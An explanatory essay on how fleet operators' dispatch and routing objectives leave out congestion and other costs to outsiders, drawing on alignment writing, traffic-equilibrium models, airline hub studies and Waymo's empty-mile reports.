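# Fleet operators' private objectives and the costs their optimizing systems impose on others

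## What a fleet operator optimizes and which costs it leaves out

A fleet operator is a firm whose software steers many vehicles, trips or prices at once, whether or not the firm owns them. Examples include Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in ten American metropolitan areas, Uber, and the makers of navigation apps and of software that recommends rents to landlords. Each of these systems has a private objective, the quantity it maximizes or minimizes, such as profit or each user's travel time. A system can optimize its objective exactly as the operator intends and still impose costs on people who never dealt with the operator. Economists have written about such costs for a century, mostly with pollution in mind. In research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want, the same problem appears as the question of whose goals those are.

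A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers under the direction of a central dispatch program. When someone in a quiet western district of San Francisco requests a ride downtown, the program picks a car, which drives empty to the pickup. After the drop-off, the program must leave the car where it is, send it empty to a busier district, or send it to the depot to charge. A robotaxi operator makes this choice for every car, whereas in ride-hailing, where people drive the trips that riders book through an app, drivers make much of it themselves. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) models a fleet manager who maximizes expected profit, which is what each trip earns after operating costs, minus the cost of moving empty cars around. A Waymo car can run down its battery in about six hours of continuous city driving, and in a case study with New York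 trip records, a plan that tracked each car's charge earned at least 10.5% more than a stand-in for one that ignored it.

The rider's wait counts too. *Dispatching and Pricing in Two-Sided Spatial Queues* (2025) has an objective for a ride-hailing platform which, with the notation slightly trimmed, comes to

$$R - w_s L_s - w_o L_o - w_p L_p - w_q L_q$$

$R$ is revenue per unit of time. $L_s$ and $L_o$ are the numbers of drivers in service and idle, $L_p$ and $L_q$ are the numbers of riders waiting for their car and waiting in the queue, and each $w$ is the cost that the platform attaches to one such person. The formula includes only drivers and customers. It leaves out the bus passengers stuck behind an empty car on its way downtown and the family on the side street where the car waits. The missing term would be $w_x L_x$, where $L_x$ is the number of outsiders whom the fleet is holding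 up at a given moment and $w_x$ is the value of their time. By omitting this term, the operator in effect sets $w_x$ to zero.

Other dispatch models have the same gap. *Sequential Decision-making for Ride-hailing Fleet Control* (Pilot and Siddig, 2025) surveys the measures that researchers use to judge dispatch systems. It lists fares, the costs of driving and charging, riders' waiting and detour times, and the number of requests served or lost. It also lists unfairness to customers in outlying areas whose requests the system keeps rejecting, but not delay to other road users. Both this framework and the model of Afèche and colleagues take travel times as given, so a program built on either cannot account for its own cars slowing traffic, even when they slow each other. These are academic models, and firms keep their production code private, so a real dispatcher may contain penalties that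 no outsider has seen.

Complaints about Waymo are consistent with a gap between what an operator optimizes and the costs it imposes on others. They show who bears those costs, though not how large they are. In June 2026, residents of Westchester, in Los Angeles, said that Waymo's cars were parking on their blocks at all hours and turning quiet streets into staging areas (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026). By the following month, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had contacted the state about Waymos that made the July 4th traffic jam worse (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026).

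### Lost time and moved money

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who did not agree to it, and for which nobody pays. When the externality is a cost, the private cost of an activity is lower than its social cost, and people do too much of it. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* describes this as a missing market, which leads the decision-maker to use some input as if its price were zero. For a dispatcher, that input is road space at rush hour.

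The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people harmed by an activity can sometimes strike a deal with whoever is responsible for it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) lists the conditions as clear property rights, low bargaining costs and no important gaps in what either side knows. Traffic meets none of them, because thousands of drivers lose a few seconds each, none of them owns the road, and none can tell which car held them up. Lawsuits don't solve the problem either. CORE Econ points out that a driver who skids into somebody's house has to pay for the damage in most countries, but isn't charged for adding to congestion. A robotaxi operator therefore has a financial reason to care about crashes that doesn't apply to delay.

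Delay uses up hours that nobody gets back. Other effects, which economists call pecuniary externalities, reach people only through market prices. Landymore (2026), in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, reported that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo's cars are pushing down its members' pay. If the union is right, riders or the companies gain at least part of what the drivers lose.

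A rent increase, with invented figures, shows the difference between a transfer and a deadweight loss. If a landlord raises the rent from $2,000 to $2,100 and the tenant stays, the tenant is $100 a month poorer and the landlord $100 richer. This is a transfer, because the same person still lives in the same flat. Now suppose the tenant would have paid at most $2,050, so they leave and the flat stands empty. Keeping it occupied would have cost the landlord $300 a month in wear and upkeep, so $1,750 of value ($2,050 minus $300) is lost each month. Economists call this a deadweight loss. The sign of such a loss after a price rise is a fall in quantity, such as homes that stand empty or trips that people give up, which is why vacancies matter in the dispute over rent-setting software. A pure transfer can still be unjust, but that requires a different argument from one about waste.

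### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and the researcher Avital Balwit apply this body of economics to AI systems. They call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others, and socially aligned when its goals take account of the welfare of everyone it affects.

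They illustrate the difference with two developers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants the program to be free of racial bias. The program uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its choices are still biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarization, and changes nothing. His system did what he built it to do, but social alignment failed.

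Korinek and Balwit then retell the story, this time with Mark dismayed by the polarization. The program and its effects are the same, but the failure is now one of direct alignment, since he gave the system too narrow a goal. The remedy also depends on the operator's attitude, because a dismayed operator needs a better-specified goal, while an indifferent one needs a reason to care about the polarization.

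A single case can involve both a private objective and an ordinary mistake. In May 2026 a resident of a dead-end street in Atlanta told WSB-TV that about 50 Waymos had come through between six and seven one morning; neighbors said the cars were empty. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, Waymo said its cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand, and conceded that this should not come at the neighborhood's expense. It also said it had worked with its fleet partner to address the routing behavior, but did not specify what had gone wrong. Waiting near demand serves Waymo's private objective. Driving into a cul-de-sac and back out dozens of times earns it nothing and looks like a mistake. Waymo had its own reasons to fix that, but it has much weaker reasons to stop waiting near demand.

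A socially aligned system may still harm some people. Korinek and Balwit want the harm weighed against the benefits, so a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having. For some uses, such as many forms of mass surveillance, they think the harm may be too great for any benefit to justify. The same weighing applies to sending an empty car downtown. Suppose the trip delays other drivers by $2 worth of time. The car should go if the trip adds $3 to the operator's expected profit, but not if it adds only $1. A dispatcher that leaves out the $2 will send the car in both cases.

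Weighing one person's loss against another's gain requires a standard, and people disagree about which to use. One standard adds up everyone's consumption. The $100 rent rise doesn't change that total, because the landlord's gain cancels the tenant's loss. Another standard, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the worst-off person, so the rise counts in full if that person is the tenant. Voting does not reliably settle the disagreement. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method of combining individual rankings avoids such problems unless it lets one person dictate the result.

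Korinek and Balwit require only a partial ordering of social preferences. People who cannot agree on a full ranking may still agree that A is better than both B and C, while leaving B and C unranked. A system is socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings that society does agree on. Where society has no agreed ranking, any choice the system makes may be compatible with alignment. Sometimes society agrees that firms should be free to choose. A company whose better software takes customers from a rival harms the rival, but most societies accept that as competition.

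This answer is sensible, but it helps least with the questions about fleets that people argue over most. Hardly anyone would defend pointless loops through a cul-de-sac, but people disagree about whether a shorter wait for riders justifies more cars on a residential street, and the ordering may well have a gap there. Korinek and Balwit leave such gaps to governance, which has to establish a social preference before any system can follow it.

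One could object that this is not an alignment problem. If the dispatcher does what its operator wants, the objection goes, then the AI system is not at fault. The operator's interests conflict with other people's, and settling such conflicts is the law's job, as it was for factory smoke. Some researchers define alignment in this narrower way, as an AI system trying to do what its operator wants.

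Korinek and Balwit accept a good part of this. They trace social misalignment to conflicts between individual and group goals, and they expect the norms that bind operators to reach AI systems "by extension". But this works only if the operator obeys the norms and the system reliably does what the operator wants. They argue that where either condition fails, some norms should apply to the system directly. In lending, for example, bias is easier to establish in an algorithm than it was in the decisions of individual loan officers. They add that new capabilities can make existing law inadequate, as with mass surveillance, which needed no legal limit while the cost of labor kept it rare.

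The objection seems right about the cause but weaker on the remedy. An inspector can check the routing program or its logs to see whether it follows a rule against sending empty cars down a certain street, which is easier than asking thousands of drivers why they turned left. The operator will still be responsible when the program breaks the rule, so a norm for the system works alongside the law that applies to its owner.

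### Three corrections, and the effect of scale

A corrective charge is a tax or toll equal to the cost an action imposes on others. Helbling traces the idea to the British economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A limit forbids or caps an action, however much the operator would pay to take it. A change of objective includes the outside cost, or a proxy for it, in the quantity the system optimizes.

In the formula above, a charge makes the operator pay $w_x L_x$, a limit rules out some dispatch plans, and a change of objective adds the missing term to the program. Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to bans when there would be too much of an activity without regulation but some of it is still worth having, which is true of most driving. All three corrections require someone to know roughly how large the harm is, and operators may have little incentive to find out.

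Suppose a robotaxi on its way to a pickup delays a hundred other drivers by two seconds each. The total is 200 seconds, too little for anyone to sue over or tax. If 4,000 cars each do this ten times a day, the total exceeds 2,200 hours daily. The delays are hypothetical, but 4,000 is the size of Waymo's fleet as of October 2026, and the company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, by Hubbard's (2026) count in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

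Multiplying one car's effect by the number of cars probably understates the total, because an extra car delays others more on a nearly full road than on an empty one. The cars also share a program. Human drivers disagree about where to wait for the next fare, so their errors partly cancel, but a dispatch system using one estimate of demand can send dozens of cars to the same few blocks. A good system will spread them out, but it does so to shorten pickup times, not to reduce traffic on those blocks. A fault in a shared program can also affect many cars at once. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars after fewer than a dozen incidents in which its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes.

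Scale changes the incentive to raise rents. A landlord with one flat who asks too much loses the tenant to the building next door and gains nothing. When one objective governs the rents of thousands of flats, the others can make up for the rent lost on an empty one, since the tenant who leaves adds to the demand for them. On the road, scale also has the opposite effect, because the more cars an operator has on a street, the more of the delay they cause falls on its own fleet.

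## How much of the congestion it causes a fleet pays for itself

An operator internalizes the cost of congestion, bearing it itself and so having a reason to take it into account, insofar as its cars delay one another. A corrective charge needs to cover only the rest. How much remains depends on how much delay one more car causes and on what other drivers do when the operator holds a car back.

### The delay that one more car causes

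Transport planners often estimate travel times with a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964:

$$t = t_0\left(1 + 0.15\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^4\right)$$

Here $t_0$ is the time a trip takes on an empty road, $v$ is the number of cars per hour that want to use the road, and $c$ is its capacity. One more car slows each of the other $v$ cars by a tiny amount, $dt/dv$. Multiplying that amount by $v$ gives the total delay to everyone else:

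$$v\,\frac{dt}{dv} = 0.6\,t_0\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^4$$

On a road that takes 10 minutes to drive when empty, a driver adds about 22 seconds in total to other people's trips when traffic is at half of capacity. At capacity, the driver spends 11.5 minutes on the road and adds 6 minutes to other people's trips. At 120% of capacity, the driver's own trip takes about 13.1 minutes, only about a minute and a half longer than at capacity, but the delay to others roughly doubles to 12.4 minutes.

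The formula is a rough average. It assumes steady traffic, so it can't represent a queue that builds up through rush hour and delays people who arrive much later. It also counts vehicles instead of people, although delaying a full bus by a minute does far more harm than delaying an empty robotaxi.

If an operator owns a tenth of the cars on the road, its fleet bears 0.6 of the 6 minutes of delay and other people bear 5.4. This calculation holds everyone's route fixed, but drivers choose their routes partly in response to one another.

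### Drivers who choose for themselves

Pigou, the economist behind the corrective charge, used an example with two roads between the same two places. Suppose the wide road always takes one hour, and the narrow road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it. Even if everyone takes the narrow road, the trip takes only an hour, so nobody can lose by choosing it. Everyone therefore takes it, and the average trip takes one hour. This is the user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by switching routes on their own.

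The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time for all drivers together. In Pigou's example the average trip takes

$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1$$

hours, which is lowest when half the drivers use each road. The narrow road then takes 30 minutes and the average trip 0.75 hours. Nobody is worse off than at the user equilibrium, and half the drivers save 30 minutes. But the pattern doesn't last if people choose for themselves, because anyone on the wide road can save half an hour by switching. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes the system optimum as the result of a single agent choosing routes for everyone.

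Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that when the time on every road rises linearly with traffic, total travel time at the user equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum, whatever the shape of the network. Pigou's two roads reach that limit, since 1 divided by 0.75 is 4/3. The limit is higher when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If the narrow road took $x^4$ hours, matching the fourth power in the planners' formula, the ratio would be about 2.15. If there is no restriction on how steeply travel time can rise, the ratio has no limit.

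Roughgarden and Tardos also describe Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every trip longer. Two routes each combine a stretch that always takes one hour with a stretch that takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of all traffic using it. Traffic splits evenly, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. A new road that takes no time to drive then connects the two congestible stretches. Each driver can now save time by using both stretches, so everyone does, and every trip takes 2 hours. A single operator controlling all the cars would leave the new road unused and keep every trip at 1.5 hours.

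Charges can bring individual drivers to the system optimum because drivers would settle there if each counted the delay to others along with their own time. In Pigou's example, a charge worth half an hour on the narrow road does this. With half the traffic there, the narrow road takes 30 minutes and the charge is equivalent to another 30, which equals the hour on the wide road.

In models of actual cities the gap is much smaller than 4/3. Battifarano and Qian (2023), in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, calculated that moving from the user equilibrium to the system optimum would cut total travel time by 3.8% in Sioux Falls, a common test network, and by 1.2% in Pittsburgh. These figures cover only route choice, because the model fixes the number of trips. Drivers who ignore the 6 minutes they impose on others also make some trips that aren't worth the total time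 they take from the driver and everyone else, and better routing wouldn't prevent those trips.

### The same roads with a few large fleets

Now suppose that $n$ operators of equal size control all the cars in Pigou's example, and that each minimizes the total travel time of its own fleet. Each has $1/n$ of the traffic and sends an amount $y$ of it down the narrow road. The operator's total time is

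$$y\,x + \left(\frac{1}{n} - y\right)$$

where $x$ is still the share of all cars on the narrow road. One more car there spends $x$ hours on the trip and slows the operator's other $y$ cars, so it costs the operator $x + y$. On the wide road it would cost 1. The operator stops adding cars to the narrow road when the two are equal:

$$x + y = 1$$

Since the fleets are identical, $y = x/n$, and therefore

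$$x = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

A single operator puts half its cars on each road, which is the system optimum. It does this out of self-interest, because every delayed car is its own. Two operators put two thirds of the traffic on the narrow road, because each ignores the delay it causes the other's cars. As the number of operators grows, the split approaches the user equilibrium.

The correct charge follows from the same reasoning. At the system optimum, one more car on the narrow road adds 0.5 hours to the trips of the others. An operator with $1/n$ of the cars there already bears $0.5/n$ of that, so the charge should be

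$$0.5\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

| Who controls the cars | Share of traffic on the narrow road | Average trip, no charge (hours) | Correct charge (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fleet | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two fleets | 2/3 | 0.778 | 0.25 |
| Three fleets | 3/4 | 0.8125 | 0.333 |
| Ten fleets | 10/11 | 0.917 | 0.45 |
| Individual drivers | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If an hour is worth $20, an individual driver should pay $10 to use the narrow road, and an operator with half the traffic should pay $5 per car. The operator already bears the other $5 as delay to its own fleet, and charging it the full $10 would make it count that delay twice. The lower charge therefore doesn't favor big companies, though it can look that way. The charge should depend on the operator's share of the cars on the congested road, so a company with a tenth of a city's traffic and half the cars around the stadium after a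 game should pay half the full charge there.

Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009) proved in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* that when equal fleets all travel between the same two points, adding competitors makes traffic less efficient on a network of any shape, though never worse than with individual drivers. This is not guaranteed when fleets differ in size or destination. Companies that merge can then have longer total travel times than before, and their remaining competitors can gain from the merger.

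### When other drivers fill the space

Drivers who choose their own routes can undo a robotaxi operator's restraint. If the wide road in Pigou's example takes 48 minutes instead of an hour, and there are only individual drivers, 80% of them use the narrow road and both roads take 48 minutes. If one operator then controls 10% of the cars, it moves them all to the wide road to stop them from slowing one another. The narrow road briefly becomes faster, so some individual drivers switch to it until both roads take 48 minutes again. Every trip then takes as long as it did before, including those of the operator's own passengers.

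The restraint helps only once the fleet exceeds 20% of all cars, because then too few individual drivers remain to fill the narrow road. In Pigou's original version, individual drivers are all on the narrow road already, so a fleet of any size helps. Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, established conditions under which such a threshold exists. It is about 25% in their three-road example. They also proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that total delay never rises as the fleet's share grows when separate roads run side by side between two places.

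On more complicated networks, total travel time can rise. Battifarano and Qian constructed a case in which an operator has almost three quarters of its cars on one road and about a quarter on another, longer road full of other people's cars. It can send its few remaining cars down either road. The short road is better for traffic as a whole, but the operator picks the long one to keep those cars out of the way of the larger part of its fleet. In their calculation, the operator saves about 0.05 units of travel time and everyone else loses about 0.13, so total travel time rises by less than a hundredth of a percent. They call the example contrived and leave open whether the same thing happens on real networks, but it shows that an operator can respond to congestion among its own cars by moving that congestion onto other people.

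A large enough fleet can also bring a whole city to the system optimum while individual drivers still choose their own routes. Battifarano and Qian estimate that this takes 33% of vehicles in Sioux Falls and at most 83% in Pittsburgh, provided that the fleet serves the most useful trips. They cite an estimate that ride-hailing accounts for at most 14% of vehicle miles in the largest American urban areas, and that share is split among several companies. No robotaxi or ride-hailing operator is close to the size at which its self-interest would make a congestion charge unnecessary.

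### Size without a common objective

Navigation apps do guide a large share of drivers, with Battifarano and Qian estimating that about 55% of American drivers use one that Google owns. But the derivation above assumes an operator that minimizes its fleet's total travel time, and an app that finds the fastest route for each user separately doesn't do this. When it sends a thousand people down the same street, it takes the delay they cause one another as given, as drivers choosing their own routes would. It therefore internalizes none of that delay, whatever its share of traffic.

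The same problem appeared in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), which simulated driverless cars learning routes by trial and error over many days, each rewarded only for shortening its own trip. When such cars made up 40% of traffic in a model of Ingolstadt, Germany, other drivers' travel times rose by 1.7%. The simulated humans could not change their habits in response, so the figure may not carry over to a real city. The effect can also differ among drivers. In the simulations of *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), self-serving driverless cars filled the most favorable routes, and human drivers in some parts of the network lost time while others gained time or saw no change.

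*Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) classifies fleets by the weights their operators put on their own total travel time and on everyone else's. A selfish operator gives other drivers' time a weight of zero, and a social one weighs all travel time equally. A disruptive operator gives other drivers' time a negative weight, so it gains when they are slower. A company whose main competitor is the private car might have a reason to do this, although it is hard to slow other people's cars on a shared road without slowing its own.

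Battifarano and Qian argue that Google has the means to route its users as a fleet and a motive to do so, since shorter trips on average would keep people on the app even if some of them got worse routes on some days. Robotaxi companies already direct all their cars from one program. To account for the delays those cars cause one another, the program also has to include their effect on travel times, which the dispatch model of Afèche and colleagues leaves out.

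### A dominant fleet also sets fares

According to the formula, a single operator with all the traffic needs no congestion charge. But the derivation fixes the number of trips and leaves out fares, so it doesn't show that cities should welcome a monopoly. An operator without competitors can raise fares or put fewer cars on the road, and riders lose more from this than they would from some extra traffic.

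The right charge also depends on the operator's market power. Suppose a hypothetical robotaxi trip costs the operator $10, including delay to its own fleet, and costs other road users $3. The trip is worth making if the rider values it at $13 or more. Competition would keep the fare near $10, so a $3 charge would bring it to the right level. A dominant operator might charge $15 without any congestion charge, which turns away riders who would have paid $13 or $14. If the $3 charge then raises the fare to $16.50, it turns away more people whose trips were worth their full cost. Some of them will drive instead, in private cars that take up as much road as a robotaxi.

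The right charge for congestion alone is therefore too high for an operator that overcharges its riders. A regulator could set a lower charge, but would need to know how far fares exceed costs, which the operator has every reason to hide. It would be simpler to charge for congestion and deal with the monopoly separately by keeping the market open to competitors.

### Whether airlines internalize their own delays

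Nobody has measured whether a large robotaxi fleet limits its traffic to avoid delaying its own cars. Economists have studied the same question for decades in airlines, where one company can operate most of the flights at a congested airport. Many of these airports are hubs, where an airline's passengers from many cities change planes. In theory, an airline that dominates its hub should avoid scheduling too many flights at once, because most of the planes waiting for the runway are its own.

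Joseph Daniel argued in 1995 that a dominant airline can do little to shorten the queue by moving flights out of the busy period. Smaller airlines that also want to fly then will take the places, and the queue will stay about as long. The same thing happens on the narrow road when individual drivers fill the space a fleet has left. Jan Brueckner disagreed in 2002. In his model, a dominant airline takes into account the delay it causes its own flights, so its congestion fee should fall as its share of the airport rises. He also found shorter delays at the more concentrated of the 25 busiest American airports.

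The largest test came a year later, when Mayer and Sinai's *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays* examined more than 66 million flights at over 250 airports between 1988 and 2000. They measured delay against the shortest feasible time for each route. Flights leaving a hub took up to 7.2 minutes longer than flights leaving other airports, and flights arriving at a hub took up to 4.5 minutes longer. The hub airline's own flights bore most of this delay.

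An operator can bear nearly all the delay it causes and still choose a lot of delay, so congestion at a dominant airline's hub doesn't rule out internalization. Mayer and Sinai attribute this congestion to the value of connections. An airline that already flies from its hub to 50 cities creates 100 new connecting routes, counting both directions, when it adds another city. Passengers want short waits between flights, so the airline schedules its planes close together and accepts the resulting queue.

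To test whether airlines internalize the congestion they cause, one study compared airports by concentration, which is high when a few airlines operate most of the flights. Where concentration was 20 percentage points higher, travel time was 0.3 to 1.4 minutes shorter per flight, depending on whether the estimate allowed for permanent differences between airports. The direction fits Brueckner's theory, but the effect is small and could have another cause, because a dominant airline that cuts flights to keep fares high also shortens the queue. Later work that measured delay against the published schedule found no sign of internalization, so the result depends partly on how delay is measured.

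Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, modeled the queues for landing and takeoff at 27 major American airports minute by minute. They separated the delay that each plane imposes on its own airline from the delay it imposes on others, which let them test whether airlines set schedules as if they count the delay to their own planes or ignore it. According to ACCESS's summary of the dispute in *Airport Congestion Management* (2009), Daniel's work with various coauthors suggests that airlines ignore the delay to their own planes.

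The answer affects how much each airline should be charged. If Brueckner is right, according to ACCESS, a uniform toll at an airport with one or two dominant airlines puts too much pressure on them to shrink and too little on the small ones. If Daniel is right, every flight should pay the full cost of the delay it causes. Daniel and Harback (2009), in *Pricing the major US hub airports*, estimated substantial gains from congestion fees in either case, but warned that it would be a costly mistake to charge airlines as if they ignored their own delays when they don't.

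Daniel's argument seems stronger on city streets than at airports, because a driver can fill vacated road space just by changing route, while a small airline needs a plane, a crew and a gate to take over a vacant place in the schedule. For fleets of the present size, though, a city can set a charge without settling the dispute. Even if one company ran all the ride-hailing trips in a city and had 14% of the cars on the 10-minute road at capacity, the charge should be worth 6 minutes per car if the company ignores the delays it causes its own cars, and about 5.2 if it takes them into account. If the company had half the cars on the road, the two figures would be 6 minutes and 3.

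## Empty miles: why vehicles drive without passengers

An empty car takes up as much road as a full one. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, divides a robotaxi's working day into three periods. In period 1 the car has no request and either waits or drives to where one is more likely. In period 2 it drives to a rider who has booked it, and in period 3 it carries that rider. Empty miles are those driven in periods 1 and 2. An operator can reduce them, but if it keeps too few cars idle, riders wait longer and the fleet may even drive more.

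### Why short waits need idle cars

A rider who wants a car within a few minutes needs one nearby that has nothing to do. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, start from simple accounting. Suppose $Q$ trips begin each minute, the average drive to a pickup takes $T$ minutes, and the average ride takes $t$ minutes. A fleet of $L$ cars then splits into

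$$L = I + TQ + tQ$$

where $I$ is the number of idle cars, $TQ$ the number on their way to a pickup, and $tQ$ the number carrying passengers. Solving for $Q$ gives the trips that the fleet can serve per minute:

$$Q = \frac{L - I}{t + T}$$

The pickup time $T$ falls as the number of idle cars $I$ rises, because the nearest one is closer. If cars drove in straight lines at a constant speed, four times as many idle cars would halve the pickup time. The table applies this to an invented district with 100 cars and 15-minute rides, where 16 idle cars give a pickup time of 5 minutes.

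| Idle cars | Driving to a pickup | Carrying passengers | Pickup time (minutes) | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 31 | 2.5 | 123 |
| 25 | 16 | 59 | 4 | 237 |
| 16 | 21 | 63 | 5 | 252 |
| 4 | 38 | 58 | 10 | 230 |
| 1 | 57 | 42 | 20 | 170 |

Cutting the number of idle cars from 64 to 16 doubles the number of trips and makes riders wait two and a half minutes longer. But cutting it below about 12 reduces the number of trips. With one idle car, nearly the whole fleet is busy, but more than half of it is driving empty to distant pickups.

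A wild goose chase, as Castillo and colleagues call it, starts when demand is high and the program immediately sends the nearest idle car to every request, even if that car is across town. The long drive ties up the car, so the next rider gets one from even farther away. In ride-hailing, drivers also earn less per hour when they spend more time on pickups, and some log off, which makes the shortage worse. Robotaxis don't log off, but the rest applies to them too. It doesn't apply to taxis that people hail on the street, because those have no pickup drive.

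In their model, the problem begins when the ratio of idle cars to cars heading for a pickup drops below a threshold between 0.25 and 0.5. They checked this against Uber's Manhattan records from the winter of 2016–17. The ratio was below 0.5 in 11.4% of half-hour periods and below 0.25 in 1.4%. When it was that low, pickup times jumped and more riders canceled.

Their remedy is surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high so that some people give up and a few cars stay idle. Knoepfle worked at Uber, which relies on surge pricing, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his connection to the company. A platform could also turn some requests away or refuse to send cars beyond a certain distance. The published version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025), accepts that some changes to the matching program can also avoid the problem.

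Idle cars can therefore reduce empty miles. With 25 idle cars, the fleet in the invented district serves slightly more trips per hour than with 4, and the average pickup drive takes 4 minutes instead of 10. The idle cars do not need to drive if they have somewhere to park.

### When circling is cheaper than parking

Whether an idle car parks depends on what parking costs. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, compared the options for driverless cars in downtown San Francisco, where people who paid for parking spent an average of $2.94 an hour. An electric car circling at 8.7 miles an hour, the average speed on the main downtown streets in the afternoon peak, costs $1.98 an hour to run. Circling more slowly would cost even less, because the car would cover fewer miles.

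Driverless cars can create slow traffic on their own. Millard-Ball simulated driverless cars with no other traffic, each turning onto the slowest available street at every intersection without communicating with the others. With 4,000 cars, their speed fell below 2 kilometers an hour (1.2 miles an hour), at which circling costs $0.48 an hour. If every car used its cheapest option at that cost, 40% of trips downtown would end with the car circling. If circling cost $1.98 an hour, only 6% would, and most of the other cars would drive to free street parking farther out.

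These are privately owned cars whose owners are at work or in a shop. Millard-Ball expects shared fleets to ease the problem without ending it, because a fleet large enough for rush hour has spare cars at midday, and the cheapest options would be to let them circle or park them free on the street. But a robotaxi operator has a reason to avoid circling in the slowest traffic, since a car stuck in a jam can't get to the next rider and the $0.48 doesn't include the lost fare. Free parking close to demand is better for the operator than circling, which fits what the residents of Westchester saw on their blocks. The parked cars then take up curb space that other people want to use, rather than road space.

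### Waymo's miles in California

Waymo must report its mileage to the Public Utilities Commission every quarter. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up the reports from August 2023, when the company began full commercial service in San Francisco, to December 2025. Over those 29 months, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles. Passengers were on board for 53.6% of those miles, and the other 40 million or so were empty. The average trip therefore took about 6.3 miles of driving, of which 3.4 were with a passenger and 2.9 were empty.

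The passenger share was 36% in the first month and rose as the service grew, but it has stayed between 55% and 57% since mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8.

Longer rides account for some of the rise in the passenger share. The first month's figures imply an average ride of about 2.9 miles, and the figures for the end of 2025 imply about 3.6. Abdelhalim says rides have recently grown longer because of new suburban areas and freeway trips. If rides had stayed at 2.9 miles, the same drop in empty miles would have brought the passenger share to only about 51%.

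Empty miles driven to pickups fell slowly and steadily as a share of the total, probably because a larger fleet with more riders is spread more evenly. Those driven while waiting or repositioning rose and fell without a trend.

The time between one passenger's drop-off and the next one's pickup fell by an average of 3.15% a month, to about 18 minutes at the end of 2025. It averaged 28.6 minutes over the whole period, and a steady decline at that rate would mean it started near 44. If a car covers 2.8 empty miles in 18 minutes, it averages just over 9 miles an hour, including any time parked. At 20 miles an hour it would be moving for a little under half of the gap, and in slow downtown traffic for nearly all of it. The calculation is rough because the miles may include trips to the depot that the gap excludes.

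Robotaxi companies have had most of the rest of these reports redacted as confidential. The public can see monthly totals for the state, but not where or at what hour the empty miles occurred, or how Los Angeles differs from San Francisco. The totals also don't separate miles driven toward expected demand from miles spent circling or returning to a depot.

Without data on when and where these miles were driven, outsiders can't use the planners' formula to estimate how much delay the miles cause. Forty million empty miles could cause little delay if most were driven late at night, or serious delay if they were concentrated downtown at five in the afternoon.

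### Human drivers and robotaxis compared

According to Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* (2026), robotaxis drive about as much without passengers as ordinary taxis do. Whether that's right depends on which miles one counts.

Abdelhalim compares Waymo with an estimate that more than 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty. The estimate comes from *Impacts of Ridesourcing on VMT, Parking Demand, Transportation Equity, and Travel Behavior* (Henao, Marshall and Janson, 2019). One of the three drove for Uber and Lyft around Denver in the fall of 2016, logging 416 rides over 4,951 miles, and parked as soon as possible after each drop-off to keep the estimate low. 40.8% of the miles were empty, or about 30% without the drive home at the end of each shift.

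The most complete data for human drivers come from Toronto, which requires ride-hailing companies to submit a record of every trip, divided into the same three periods as in California. The city also removes the overlap when a driver has two apps open at once. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) found that about a third of the distance driven in 2025 was empty. Drivers spent a larger share of their time without a passenger, about 48% of their hours on the app, up from 36% in 2022. Drivers who park between rides add empty hours without adding empty miles.

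Waymo's share of 43–45% looks much worse than Toronto's third. Dividing by the number of trips changes the picture:

| Service | Miles with a passenger, per trip | Empty miles per trip | Empty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California, end of 2025 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 44% |
| Ride-hailing, Toronto, 2025 | about 5 | about 2.8 | about a third |
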